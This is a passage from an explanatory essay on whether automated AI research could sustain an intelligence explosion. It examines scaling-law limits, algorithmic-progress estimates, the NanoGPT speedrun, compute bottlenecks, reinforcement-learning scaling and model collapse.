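But E depends on the training recipe and the text, so it isn't a constant of language. Liu describes the floor as containing "at least" the average entropy of the next token. It may contain more, because a fit estimates the loss one recipe would reach with unlimited model size and data. If that recipe's networks failed to learn some pattern in the text at any size, the fitted E would include the extra loss, and another recipe could reach a lower loss. The entropy itself depends on which text researchers choose and how much of it the model receives before each prediction. A name in the tenth chapter of a novel is easier to predict after nine chapters than after one page. Even for a single set of runs, the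 estimate of E depends on how researchers count parameters.

A model that reached the entropy of human text might be far better than people at many things, because people write down much that they could not have predicted. For example, a chemist can find the melting point of a new compound by reading an instrument, then publish the number. A perfect predictor would have to get as close to that number as the preceding text allows, which could take a better understanding of chemistry than anyone has. Similarly, an author can copy the product of two ten-digit numbers from a calculator, but the predictor has to work it out. The fact that people wrote the text therefore doesn't limit a model to human ability. How much of this greater ability a real network could learn from prediction is unknown.

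Even perfect prediction wouldn't guarantee new discoveries. An ideal predictor would reproduce common mistakes as often as people make them. If a text introduces an amateur's proof of a famous open problem, the most accurate continuation is probably a flawed proof. The model might have the knowledge to do better, but its training would have rewarded it for matching the author. Loss also measures how well a model predicts existing text, and a discovery may require ideas that are rare or absent in that text. Liu considers low loss necessary for good performance but possibly not sufficient, since it measures how well a model can "recite and imitate human texts".

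The ceiling argument also leaves out gains that don't require lower loss. Later training, including reinforcement learning, can change how a model uses its knowledge, and if a model costs less to run, more copies can work on research even if each copy is no more capable. A minimum loss on one body of text limits how well a model can predict that text, but a further argument is needed to show that it also limits the model's ability to do research.

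### From tasks to research output

Time horizons come closer than loss to measuring the ability to do long pieces of work. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent, where length is the time the task takes a skilled person. METR estimates it by timing people on a set of tasks, running the model on the same tasks and fitting a curve for how its success rate falls as the tasks get longer. A two-hour horizon means that the model succeeds about half the time on similar tasks that take people two hours. It doesn't mean that the model works for two hours or could take over any two hours of a researcher's day.

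The length of task a model can complete depends heavily on the success rate required. If fatal mistakes occurred at a constant rate, the length of task that a model could finish 80 per cent of the time would be about a third of its 50 per cent horizon. For 99 per cent, it would be about one seventieth. A model with a 50 per cent horizon of a full working day might then succeed 99 per cent of the time only on tasks that take a person seven minutes or less.

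How much that limits research depends on how easily someone can check the work. If the models that finish the 100-step task 13 and 37 per cent of the time each get five independent attempts, they succeed at least once in about 51 and 90 per cent of cases. When a quick test can pick out a successful attempt, both models are useful, and the stronger one succeeds less than twice as often as the weaker one, instead of nearly three times as often. If checking takes an expert as long as doing the work, neither may save much time, even though the stronger one succeeds more often.

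Research benchmarks test abilities that are more specific to the feedback loop. They give a model a defined research task, such as making a training program faster or reproducing a published result, and score the outcome, sometimes against human experts given the same amount of time. But the benchmark's designers have already chosen the problem and decided what counts as success. Researchers also have to choose questions, notice when a promising measurement is misleading, and decide which experiments should get scarce computing power. If AI can't do these things, people remain a bottleneck even when it scores extremely well on benchmarks, as in Tadepalli's model, where research tasks can't fully replace one another.

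The step model gives a rough idea of what the feedback loop would require. If errors fell in proportion to excess loss, halving the excess would double the length of task a model could handle. With q equal to b, these models would then have to provide 49 times as much research effort to keep progress at the same pace. That seems implausible if most research tasks are already within the models' reach or far beyond it. It is more plausible if a large share are just beyond their reach, because doubling the task length could then take models from finishing almost none of those tasks to finishing many.

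No established law relates pretraining loss to research productivity. Patel and colleagues and Hu and colleagues have recently tried to improve on loss as a predictor, but their methods predict scores on tests with known answers. To fit a law for research, someone would need many models whose losses can be compared, and a record of how much each one sped up real research over months. That would not be easy, because AI companies often change their training methods. Some forecasters use growth in time horizons to estimate the strength of the self-improvement loop, but that growth reflects all of those changes together.

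It may be better to predict research ability without using loss. Krajewski and colleagues found that predicting accuracy directly from compute worked better than predicting an intermediate measure first, because the errors of the two stages compounded. An estimate that went from compute to loss, from loss to task scores, and from task scores to research ability would have three stages where errors could compound.

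## Whether automated research can shift the scaling curve on fixed compute

On fixed hardware, a self-improving system can lower its loss only by finding a better training method. Some methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given loss by a constant factor. Others change the scaling exponent, so the saving depends on the size of the training run. How much automated research could lower the loss depends on which kinds of method remain to be found and whether finding them takes more experiments than the hardware can run.

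### Constants and exponents

This example compares a standard training recipe with two hypothetical improvements. The standard recipe's excess loss falls with compute C as C^−0.178, the exponent that follows from the corrected Chinchilla constants. Method A reaches the same loss as the standard recipe with a third of the compute at every scale. Method B has the same loss as the standard recipe at 10^20 operations, but its excess loss falls faster, as C^−0.2. The table gives each excess loss as a percentage of the standard recipe's at 10^20 operations.

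| Training compute | Standard recipe | Method A (constant) | Method B (exponent) | Compute multiplier from A | Compute multiplier from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 44% | 36% | 40% | 3 | 1.8 |
| 10^26 | 8.5% | 7.0% | 6.3% | 3 | 5.5 |

The two methods perform equally well at about 7 × 10^23 operations, slightly above Chinchilla's training compute. A laboratory that tested both at 10^22 would pick the wrong one for a run of 10^26. At 10^18, method B would look like a failure because it would need 1.8 times as much compute as the standard recipe.

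If a laboratory always trained at 10^26 operations, method B would give it a single 5.5-fold gain, just as a constant-factor method could. But a higher exponent makes later discoveries more valuable. Tripling efficiency removes 18 per cent of the excess loss when the exponent is 0.178 and 42 per cent when it is one-half. A method that raises the exponent can therefore strengthen the feedback loop, which a constant-factor gain leaves unchanged.

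### Where the exponents come from

If researchers knew why the scaling exponents have the values they do, they could say which changes would raise them. Two recent theories explain those values differently.

Beren Millidge (2026), a researcher who blogs about training models, attributes the exponents to the data. Natural text contains a few very common patterns and a vast number of rare ones. For example, the words ranked 10th to 100th by frequency make up about as much of a text as those ranked 100th to 1,000th, although the second group has ten times as many words. A model learns the common patterns first, so each further gain requires learning many more patterns than the last. Millidge expects this structure in almost any natural data, because the world is far more complex than the model and contains ever finer levels of detail.

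A small calculation shows how this produces a scaling law. Suppose that the nth most common pattern is worth n^−1.34 to the model, and that the number of patterns a model can learn is proportional to its parameters. The patterns it hasn't learned then add an excess loss that falls as N^−0.34, which is the exponent Hoffmann and colleagues measured for model size. (The 1.34 is chosen to give this result.)

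In Millidge's account, the structure of the data sets an upper bound on what a learner can achieve. A bad architecture or optimiser can keep a model from reaching that bound. Once researchers have fixed those problems, redesigning the network can't raise the bound, because rare patterns in the data stay rare. Research on a fixed body of text could still improve the scaling law's constants, for instance by reducing the number of parameters or examples needed to learn each pattern, but it couldn't make the curve steeper than the data allows.

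Researchers can change the data, though. In a schematic example, Millidge supposes that the patterns needed for advanced mathematics begin at about rank one million in ordinary web text. If filtering and synthetic examples move them up to rank 100,000 or 10,000, a model can reach the same mathematical ability with 10 to 100 times less compute and data, without any change to the network. The gain applies only to the chosen skills, however, and the model might well get worse at predicting ordinary web pages. It also can't be repeated indefinitely, since no pattern can rise above rank one.

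Liu instead traces the exponents mainly to the architecture, and finds three separate sources of excess loss.

- **Width.** A network has to represent far more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and interfere with one another. With a width of m, this adds a loss proportional to 1/m.
- **Depth.** The layers mostly do similar work, and reduce error by averaging instead of building on one another. With ℓ layers, this adds a loss proportional to 1/ℓ.
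- **Training time.** The last step of the network, called softmax, turns scores into probabilities. Text usually leaves only a few plausible next tokens, and as the model becomes confident about them, the training signal fades. The loss from incomplete training falls only as the cube root of training time.

A Transformer of width m and depth ℓ has about N = 12m²ℓ parameters. If width and depth grow in proportion, each grows as the cube root of N, so the first two terms fall as N^−1/3. Training time is roughly proportional to the amount of data, D, when the model sees each text once, so the third term falls as D^−1/3. These two exponents of one-third give an exponent of one-sixth for compute, which is close to 0.178.

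Liu fitted the formula to about 200 of the data points recovered from the Chinchilla paper and got exponents of 0.98 for width, 1.2 for depth and 0.30 for data. The theory predicts 1, 1 and 1/3. The agreement is encouraging, but the depth estimate has an error of ±0.3, so it tests the theory only loosely.

Liu then asks what would happen if researchers removed these bottlenecks. If layers built on one another, as grammar builds phrases out of words, loss might fall exponentially with depth, and depth would no longer limit performance. If the model first identified a small group of likely tokens, then chose among them, training might also converge exponentially.

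| Change to the architecture | Excess loss falls as | Compute needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| None | C^−1/6 | 64 times |
| Layers that build on one another | C^−1/5 | 32 times |
| A narrower search for the next token | C^−1/3 | 8 times |
| Both | C^−1/2 | 4 times |

The last row is Liu's "most optimistic prediction". Suppose the old and new recipes gave equal losses at some scale. If compute then grew 10,000-fold, the old recipe would need a further hundred-million-fold increase to match the new one. But the scale at which the two recipes match could be very large, because a new architecture changes the constants as well as the exponent. All of the improved exponents are hypothetical, and Liu is less confident about the narrower search than about the change to the layers.

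Returns diminish even in the best case, where each halving of the excess loss takes four times the compute. A self-improving system also could not keep raising the exponent. Liu proposes no way to reduce the interference between features, so in this theory the exponent stops rising at one-half. Still, an exponent of one-half would make the loop in the growth model much easier to sustain.

The existing evidence fits both Liu's theory and Millidge's. Kaplan and colleagues found a nearly constant exponent across kinds of text, as you would expect if the details of the data don't matter, which is Liu's view, or if all natural text has much the same structure, which is Millidge's. A better test would be to train Transformers on artificial datasets in which the frequency of patterns falls off at different rates. If the exponent changed with that rate, Millidge would be right, and architectural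 research would have less to offer than Liu hopes.

### How fast algorithms have improved

Researchers have already greatly reduced the training time needed to reach the pretraining loss of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Cunningham and colleagues mention a 700-fold reduction between 2019 and 2026. This number appears to come from an analysis by Parker Whitfill, one of the paper's contributors. METR (2026) cites it as a 707-fold speedup in elapsed time on fixed hardware, including gains from shorter number formats and from code that uses the chips better. The same METR note gives a much lower estimate by the researcher Hans Gundlach, that the cost fell about 75-fold.

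Whitfill and Gundlach agree more closely on the number of operations, which is what compute means in a scaling law. Both find that it fell by a factor of about 1.6 to 1.7 a year, which compounds to a factor of 27 to 41 over seven years. The remaining factor of roughly 17 to 26 in the 707-fold speedup would then come from running the operations faster.

That distinction matters for forecasts because a given chip has a maximum speed. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a sceptical forum post, makes this point about hardware-level optimisations and estimates that better learning methods, excluding the Transformer, have given perhaps a tenfold gain since 2018. A reply, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, argues that the post's figure of up to 20-fold for system optimisations is far too high for large runs. Those runs used 30 per cent of the hardware's peak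 speed in 2019 and between 38 and 55 per cent from 2022 to 2025, which leaves room for less than a threefold gain. These percentages don't capture one kind of gain that Whitfill counts, because a shorter number format raises the peak speed itself.

Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, calculated that training a model as good as GPT-2 had become 600 times cheaper in seven years, as Willison (2026) reports. OpenAI's original run would have cost about $43,000 on rented chips, while Karpathy's took three hours and cost $73. He compared the models by their average score on 22 tests, not by their loss. He also used newer hardware, so some of the saving came from better chips, and a laboratory with fixed hardware wouldn't get that part.

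Estimates for language models in general are higher than 1.6 times a year. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which summarises a 2024 study, attributes 60 to 95 per cent of performance gains to more compute and data, and 5 to 40 per cent to algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues take from the same study a threefold yearly fall in the compute needed for a given performance. They also cite two estimates, 3.5 and 10 times a year, for the whole process of building a model, including the training after pretraining. The GPT-2 comparisons leave out most improvements in data and later training, so their estimates should be lower. Companies increased compute very quickly in the years Epoch AI covers, and a faster-growing input accounts for more of the gains, so the small share attributed to algorithms doesn't imply that there is little room left to improve them.

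### The NanoGPT speedrun

The clearest public record of this kind of research is the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 on a fixed web-text dataset in the shortest time. Everyone uses the same eight chips, and the model has about 124 million parameters, like the smallest version of GPT-2. METR's note reports that 36 contributors set 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, cutting the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

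That is equivalent to more than sixfold a year, far above 1.6. Much of the difference arises because the first version of the code lacked methods that researchers elsewhere had already published. In its note, METR classified each record by the source of its main idea. Imported ideas gave a speedup of 6.7 times, adapted ones 3.0 times, and ideas that originated in the speedrun 1.6 times. The total is the product of these three figures. The new ideas alone gave a speedup of about 1.3 times a year. The full 31-fold gain is therefore better evidence of how quickly good programmers can apply known methods than of how quickly they can find new ones.

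Shallow and moderate changes, such as adjusting settings or switching to a better software library, account for about 21 of the 31 record times. One record gained 30 per cent mainly by adopting a newly released library. This is encouraging for automated research, which could make a model train faster without producing an idea as big as the Transformer. But the supply of such changes may be limited, and deep ideas can matter more outside the contest. For example, the Muon optimiser, introduced in the third record, was later used in large models such as Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

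By April 2026, four records credited both an AI agent and a human. In a note, METR rated all four shallow or moderate, but no more so than many recent human records. One agent found that compiled code had been ignoring a setting for months. The AI company Prime Intellect ran its own agents on a version of the contest that fixes the model, the data and the architecture. These agents were very good at searching settings and combining known methods, but struggled to come up with new ideas and needed human records to keep improving.

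In July 2026, METR estimated that each further 1 per cent improvement in speed took very roughly $2,500 of human labour. At that price, doubling the speed would take about 70 such improvements and cost $175,000. The price would probably rise, because contributors tend to use up the cheaper ideas first. The public records also omit failed attempts, so on their own they make the research look easier than it was.

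The speedrun fixes both the target and the model size, so it can't show whether a method would work better or worse in a larger run. Gundlach notes this limitation in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* and adds that contributors hack the benchmark with tricks that improve the record but aren't useful elsewhere. He still considers the speedrun a good model organism for studying algorithmic progress.

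### Gains that depend on scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) argues that the largest gains came from changes whose benefits grow with scale, such as the switch to Transformers and the Chinchilla rule for dividing compute between parameters and data. Most estimates of algorithmic progress instead assume that a better method acts like a fixed multiple of compute, which the paper argues is wrong for many of the most important methods. Cunningham and colleagues quote the paper's rates of algorithmic progress in pretraining as 1.5 times a year at small scale and 2.5 times at the frontier.

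The measured rate therefore depends on the baseline algorithm, and progress can look exponential against one baseline but be zero against another. Suppose every laboratory adopts method B from the first table and nobody invents anything afterwards. Each tenfold increase in compute then raises method B's advantage over the standard recipe by another 33 per cent. An observer who compared each year's best model with the standard recipe would report steady algorithmic progress, although there had been only one discovery, while an observer who compared it with method B would report no progress.

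If compute stopped growing, this kind of progress would stop too. Applying the historical rate of 2.5 or 3 times a year to automated research on fixed hardware may therefore overestimate progress. A hundredfold gain takes about five years at 2.5 times a year, but more than eleven at 1.5 times.

This doesn't show that a laboratory on fixed hardware would be limited to the lower rate. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that if compute stopped growing, or if an AI system were trying to improve itself on fixed compute, research might shift towards methods that make better use of small runs. Academic laboratories already do this to some extent. Nobody knows how many such methods there are, because the companies with the most resources have had little incentive to look for them.

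Scale dependence also makes it hard to use small experiments to find methods for large models. Millidge describes one common reason in a separate essay on the practice of scaling. A small model can't learn everything in the data, so it helps to build some of the structure into the network by hand. But hand-built structure never fits real data perfectly. With enough compute and data, a more general network learns the true structure, while the hand-built one keeps its errors.

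A built-in assumption can improve the scaling curve's constant but worsen its exponent. A method that made compute go three times as far at 10^20 operations, but had an exponent of 0.16 instead of 0.178, would lose its advantage at about 5 × 10^24 operations. At 10^26, the laboratory would need about 1.35 times as much compute as with the standard recipe. In a contest held at 10^20, the method would still show a large and genuine speedup.

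Small-scale discoveries can also fail to transfer for more ordinary reasons. Signals that stay stable through a dozen layers can explode or fade in a much deeper network, and the large clusters that train frontier models lose time to communication between chips, which a test on eight chips barely reveals. According to METR's note, frontier models also often use different architectures from the speedrun's small model. Some small-scale discoveries, such as Muon, do transfer, but researchers have to test them at larger scales to find out which ones, and this takes compute.

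### Whether experiments need more compute

An AI system can produce ideas much faster than a laboratory can test them. Whether this matters for self-sustaining acceleration depends on how well additional thinking can replace additional experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive the conditions for such acceleration from the same growth equation as the earlier models. In their version, research effort R depends on two inputs: labour, which people or AI systems can supply, and compute for experiments.

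The elasticity of substitution, σ, now applies to labour and compute instead of research tasks. If σ is above 1, a laboratory can make up for running few experiments by using much more labour, perhaps to design each experiment better. If σ is below 1, labour and compute are complements. The table shows research effort when compute is fixed at 1 and both inputs have equal weight.

| Research labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
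|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.00 | 1,000 | about 250,000 |

When σ is 0.5, research effort R can never exceed 2, even with an unlimited number of AI researchers. Better algorithms may let the laboratory run ever more copies, but additional copies soon add almost nothing. R is then nearly constant, so the acceleration ends if ideas get harder to find.

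If compute and labour are complements, abundant AI labour can sustain acceleration on fixed hardware only if ideas become easier to find as efficiency rises, enough to raise the growth rate without any increase in effort. But in that case a human team of constant size would already have achieved accelerating progress without AI. Nobody has observed this, Whitfill and Wu find it "fairly implausible", and Thorstad's figures show the productivity of research falling.

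When σ is above 1, compute stops being a limit in the long run, and the condition is again that r exceeds 1. When σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by the weight of labour has to exceed 1. If compute had two-thirds of the weight, leaving one-third for labour, r would have to exceed 3.

A bottleneck of this kind still allows a large speedup before progress slows. The limit of 2 in the table comes from giving compute half the weight. If compute had a weight of 10 per cent and σ stayed at 0.5, effort could rise tenfold.

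### Two estimates with opposite results

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how much compute and labour OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek bought between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that period. If compute and labour are good substitutes, companies should respond by buying much more compute per employee. For example, if the price of compute halves relative to wages, a σ of 2 implies four times as much compute per employee, while a σ of 0 implies no change.

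In the baseline version, which counts raw compute, the estimate of σ is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. A value that high would make compute and labour strong substitutes and leave room for an intelligence explosion.

Their other version assumes that researchers need experiments close to the size of the latest models, so it measures research compute by the number of frontier-sized runs a company could afford with it. Frontier models grew faster than compute got cheaper, so each experiment became more expensive, even relative to wages. The estimate of σ was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value near zero would make experiments and labour almost perfect complements. In this version, better algorithms don't relieve the shortage, because they raise the effective compute for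 experiments and for the final model by the same proportion.

The opposite results come from the same 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Some of the inputs are rough. The headcounts include staff who do no research. Whitfill and Wu estimated research compute by assuming that every company spent a third as much on research as on training in every year, as OpenAI reportedly did in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different later estimate, that only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs.

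A constant error in the ratio wouldn't affect the estimates, but a ratio that changed over time could. The frontier estimate is especially vulnerable to this problem because, if research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of frontier-sized experiments never changes, and the data can't show companies trading experiments for researchers. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the estimate "could be badly wrong" for this reason.

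The baseline is also less secure than its standard error suggests. Restricting the data to 2020 onwards lowers σ to 1.49, and calculating the price of compute differently lowers it to 0.89. The paper calls the second result qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the threshold of 1, though too close to be clearly distinct from it. These estimates therefore give little reason to favour either answer. The more important question is how large an experiment has to be before researchers can trust its result.

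### Predicting large runs from small ones

Scaling laws can help automated research because they let a laboratory learn about a large model from small ones. Liu notes that OpenAI predicted GPT-4's performance from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of its compute. If a laboratory could judge a new method from two runs, one with a ten-thousandth and one with a thousandth of the frontier model's compute, it could test about 900 methods with the compute of a single frontier run.

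Whitfill and Wu include extrapolation from smaller runs in their frontier version as a factor, x, that multiplies the number of useful experiments. If results from runs a thousandth of the size carry over to full-size runs, x is 1,000. A high but constant x speeds up research without changing the conditions for an explosion, because the supply of experiments is larger but still fixed. The conclusion would change if AI systems kept getting better at extrapolating, because x would then grow and the laboratory would get more and more information out of the same chips.

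There are reasons to doubt that x could grow very far. Researchers have to fit a new curve for each method they test, and the differences they are looking for may be tiny. With the corrected Chinchilla constants, the excess loss at 10^20 operations is about three-quarters of a nat. After a tenfold increase in compute, method B from the first table would be ahead of the standard recipe by only about 0.02 nats. That is far smaller than the uncertainty in E, so two runs would not reliably show which method has the better exponent. Small experiments are also most likely to undervalue methods whose benefits grow with scale, and those methods brought the largest gains in the past.

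### Direct experiments

Historical data can't easily separate the effects of labour and compute, because companies increased both at once. Whitfill and Wu plan to run randomised trials instead. In such a trial, a company would randomly assign research teams different amounts of compute and compare how much each team improved a model. If teams with a tenth of the compute made nearly as much progress, experiments would be a weaker bottleneck than the frontier version implies.

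Such trials would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest replacing some of the human researchers with AI agents, which would also test the kind of labour that matters for the feedback loop. It would be cheaper still to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both, but their answers might not reveal much about σ. In the table of research effort, doubling labour multiplies effort by 1.33 when σ is 0.5 and by 1.46 when σ is 2, a difference that few managers could judge. With a hundred times the labour, effort is multiplied by 1.98 and 30 respectively. An informative trial would therefore have to increase labour by a large factor, which is possible with AI agents but hardly with people.

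Two other experiments would address the questions about the curve. Researchers could retrain models with every combination of old and new algorithms and old and new data to find out how much of the measured progress came from the data. They could also take methods discovered in small runs, such as the speedrun's records, and test each one at several larger scales. This would show how well gains usually transfer and how much that varies, whereas at present there are only a few examples, such as Muon. However, checking whether a gain holds at the frontier requires a frontier-sized run, which only a few companies can afford.

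## Whether reinforcement learning and self-generated data escape the pretraining laws

The Kaplan and Chinchilla laws describe models that learn to imitate a fixed body of text. Current systems also practise on problems whose answers a program can check, use extra compute to reason before they answer, and train on text that they or earlier models have written. None of these methods has to lower the loss on web text. So anyone who argues from the pretraining laws to a limit on self-improvement also needs to show that returns from these methods diminish steeply.

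In reinforcement learning (RL), a language model attempts each problem several times and a program scores the attempts, for example by comparing the final number with a known answer or by running the model's code against tests. The training algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The model usually writes out its reasoning in a "chain of thought" before answering, and RL teaches it to make good use of longer chains, which take more inference compute (the compute a trained model uses to answer).

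### Estimates from OpenAI's charts

When OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model, it published two charts of the model's scores on AIME, a mathematics contest for school students, one against RL compute and the other against inference compute. In October 2025, Ord compared the slopes. Increasing inference compute a hundredfold raised the score from about 20 to 80 per cent, while increasing RL compute a hundredfold raised it from about 33 to 66 per cent. The slope for RL compute was therefore about half as steep, so a tenfold increase in RL compute raised the score about as much as a threefold increase in inference compute.

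At that rate, RL would need 10,000 times the compute to take a model from 20 to 80 per cent. In a later OpenAI chart covering o1 and its successor o3, scores rise at roughly the same rate, from 26 to 88 per cent as compute increases 10,000-fold. These figures are readings of published charts, not a fitted law. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes of the o1 charts, and all these scores come from versions of one contest.

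When companies did little RL, they could improve models with it for little extra compute. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that RL for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero took 3.75 per cent as much compute as pretraining. Ten times as much RL would have raised the total training compute by about a third. But once a company uses equal amounts of compute for RL and pretraining, ten times the RL multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord thought that xAI had reached this point with Grok 4 in July 2025, and that the gains from small additions of compute were nearly over.

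He also estimated that RL compute would have to grow a million-fold to produce an improvement like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. This estimate is much less reliable than the comparison of slopes because it requires converting pretraining compute into inference compute, then inference compute into RL compute, and assumes that RL methods stay the same.

### Fitted curves for reinforcement learning

Khatri and colleagues fitted curves to their own experiments, which used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour). Most of the experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 52,000 mathematics problems and tested it on 1,000 others from the same collection. The pass rate R, the share of attempts that were correct, followed

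R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

where C is RL compute, R₀ is the starting pass rate and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. When the team fitted this curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of its longest run, it closely predicted the next 50,000.

Near the ceiling, the curve has the same shape as the Chinchilla law, because the shortfall, A − R, falls roughly as C^−B. But B was about 2 for the team's best recipe, while the corresponding exponent for excess loss in pretraining is about 0.18. With a B of 2, a run has made 10 per cent of its total gain at a third of C_mid, 90 per cent at three times C_mid and 99 per cent at ten times. Getting close to the ceiling therefore takes little compute compared with pretraining, and the main limit is the height of the ceiling.

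The ceiling depends on the training method. In one recipe, calculating the last layer with more precise numbers raised the ceiling from 52 to 61 per cent. If the fit is right, the old version could not have reached 61 per cent with any amount of extra compute. Letting the model write longer chains of thought slowed its early progress but raised the ceiling. A larger model overtook the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the RL compute. Some methods that did better in short runs had lower ceilings, so a laboratory that relies on short runs to compare methods can choose the wrong one, as it can in pretraining.

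Ord's numbers imply a much flatter curve. If scores can range from 0 to 100 per cent, rising from 20 to 80 per cent with 10,000 times the compute corresponds to a B of about 0.3. This may be because contest scores respond more slowly than pass rates on problems like those used in training. Or OpenAI may have changed its problems and methods as it added compute, so that its charts join parts of several steep curves, each with a higher ceiling than the last. The charts don't contain enough information to decide between these explanations.

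Other researchers have fitted curves with no ceiling. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on mathematics problems and found that the failure rate fell as a power law in RL compute. Larger models learned more from the same compute, but this advantage grew little beyond 32 billion parameters. The models also improved on unseen mathematics tests, but hardly at all on programming and science questions, and the larger ones got worse at logic puzzles.

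It is hard to tell from a short run whether a ceiling exists. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted two curves to the same runs, one that levels off and one that gains a fixed amount from each tenfold increase in compute. The two were often nearly indistinguishable over the fitted range. They then continued training to almost twice the compute. A model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the curve with no ceiling, while one trained on mathematics and programming levelled off. Meta has reported steady gains for its model Muse Spark, consistent with the curve with no ceiling, but the early part of a levelling curve can look the same over a limited range.

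RL may not always follow a simple law. For *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents to play two video games. The average game score was a poor basis for forecasts, because designers choose rewards by rules of thumb and the size of a reward needn't reflect how much an agent has learned. An Elo-like rating, based on which agent did better on the same level, rose steadily with compute and gave good forecasts for runs up to a hundred times larger. But in one game the best model size sometimes fell as compute grew. The team argues from this that some RL environments may have no scaling law. Unlike the fixed text used in pretraining, an RL agent's experience changes with its behaviour.

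### What reinforcement learning takes from pretraining

RL can reward a correct answer only if the model sometimes produces one. A randomly initialised language model would almost never write a valid proof, so developers pretrain it first. How well RL works therefore depends partly on the pretraining laws.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, measured this dependence with chess. They pretrained language models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games, taught them to write out possible lines of play, and then used RL on puzzles with a single correct solution. Lower pretraining loss predicted higher scores after RL, and at the largest RL budget the models' rankings on these two measures had a correlation of 0.99. Models that had seen more games also gained more from each tenfold increase in RL compute. The researchers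 found the same pattern in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text.

This gives pretraining loss more predictive value than it had in comparisons between different families of models. It also means that RL compute and pretraining compute partly depend on each other. For the chess model with 20 million parameters, the best share of compute to use for RL rose from 5 to 32 per cent as the total budget grew. Stopping pretraining too early reduced the gains from RL, but beyond a certain point, extra RL helped more than extra pretraining.

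Researchers disagree about whether RL gives a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more reliably. They test this by allowing the model many attempts at each problem and counting the problems it solves at least once. If RL only made existing solutions more likely, the original model should catch up with enough attempts. In the chess experiments, RL clearly improved the score for one attempt, but in the larger models it barely changed the score for 16. Cheng and colleagues found that RL usually raised the score for one attempt and lowered it for 1,024, especially in mathematics.

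One exception was a planning task called BoxNet, where RL raised one model's success from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent with a single attempt and from 34 to 51 per cent with 1,024. Cheng and colleagues also compared the strategies that a model used before and after RL. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.2 to 2.7, but about 13 per cent of the model's answers after RL followed a strategy that had not appeared in 16 attempts by the original model. Those strategies may not have been new, because a strategy that the original model used in 2 per cent of attempts would be missing from a set of 16 about 72 per cent of the time.

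For AI research, the distinction may matter less than it seems. If only one in 10,000 of a model's proposed experiments is useful, nobody can find it without a quick way to check the proposals. Training that raised the rate to one in ten would make the model far more useful, even if it could already have proposed the same experiments. The loss of variety is still a drawback, because a later round of training may need a strategy that an earlier round suppressed.

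### Generate, check, filter and retrain

In RL, a model already learns from its own output. More generally, a self-training loop has four steps.

1. The model generates several answers to each of many problems.
2. A checker, which may be a program, a person or the model itself, judges the answers.
3. The laboratory keeps the answers that passed and may remove duplicates or very easy problems.
4. The laboratory trains the model, or a successor, on what remains, and the loop begins again.

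Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) suggest in *From AGI to ASI* that self-generated data could overcome a shortage of good human text. They also think it plausible that AI is already producing better training data for the next generation of models. Both claims are expectations rather than measured results, and whether they hold depends on how each step works in practice.

The first step determines what the loop can find. A model that solves a problem 20 per cent of the time has an 83 per cent chance of producing at least one correct answer in eight attempts. At a success rate of 1 per cent, that chance falls to about 8 per cent. If the model never solves the problem, there are no correct answers to keep, even with a perfect checker. Problems that the model always solves don't help either, because there is nothing to correct. Khatri and colleagues raised the ceiling in one experiment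 by permanently dropping problems that the model solved at least 90 per cent of the time. As a model improves, it can learn from fewer of the problems in a fixed set, so the loop needs a supply of harder ones.

### Model collapse

If a laboratory trains each model on the previous model's output without checking or filtering it, errors build up from one generation to the next. Researchers call this model collapse, and random sampling alone is enough to cause it.

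Suppose one text in a hundred contains a certain pattern, and each model perfectly learns the frequencies in its 10,000 training texts. The first model trains on real text and sees about 100 examples of the pattern, give or take 10. Each later model trains only on text from the previous one, so it inherits the earlier errors and adds its own, with no real text to correct them. Eventually, a model's training texts are likely to contain no examples, and no later model can recover the pattern. Rare patterns disappear soonest, which is a serious loss if Millidge is right that large models improve mainly by learning rare patterns.

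Real data can prevent this, as the following calculation for the same example shows.

| Training texts for each new model | Typical error in the pattern's frequency after 100 generations |
|---|---|
| Output of the previous model only | 99% |
| 90% output of the previous model, 10% new real text | 23% |
| All earlier texts, including the original real ones, plus 10,000 from the latest model | 13% |

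The error after the first generation is 10 per cent in every case. When a tenth of the training text is new real text, each generation corrects part of the error it inherits. When the laboratory keeps all the text from earlier generations, the original text stays in the collection and each new batch is a smaller share of the total, so its random errors have less effect.

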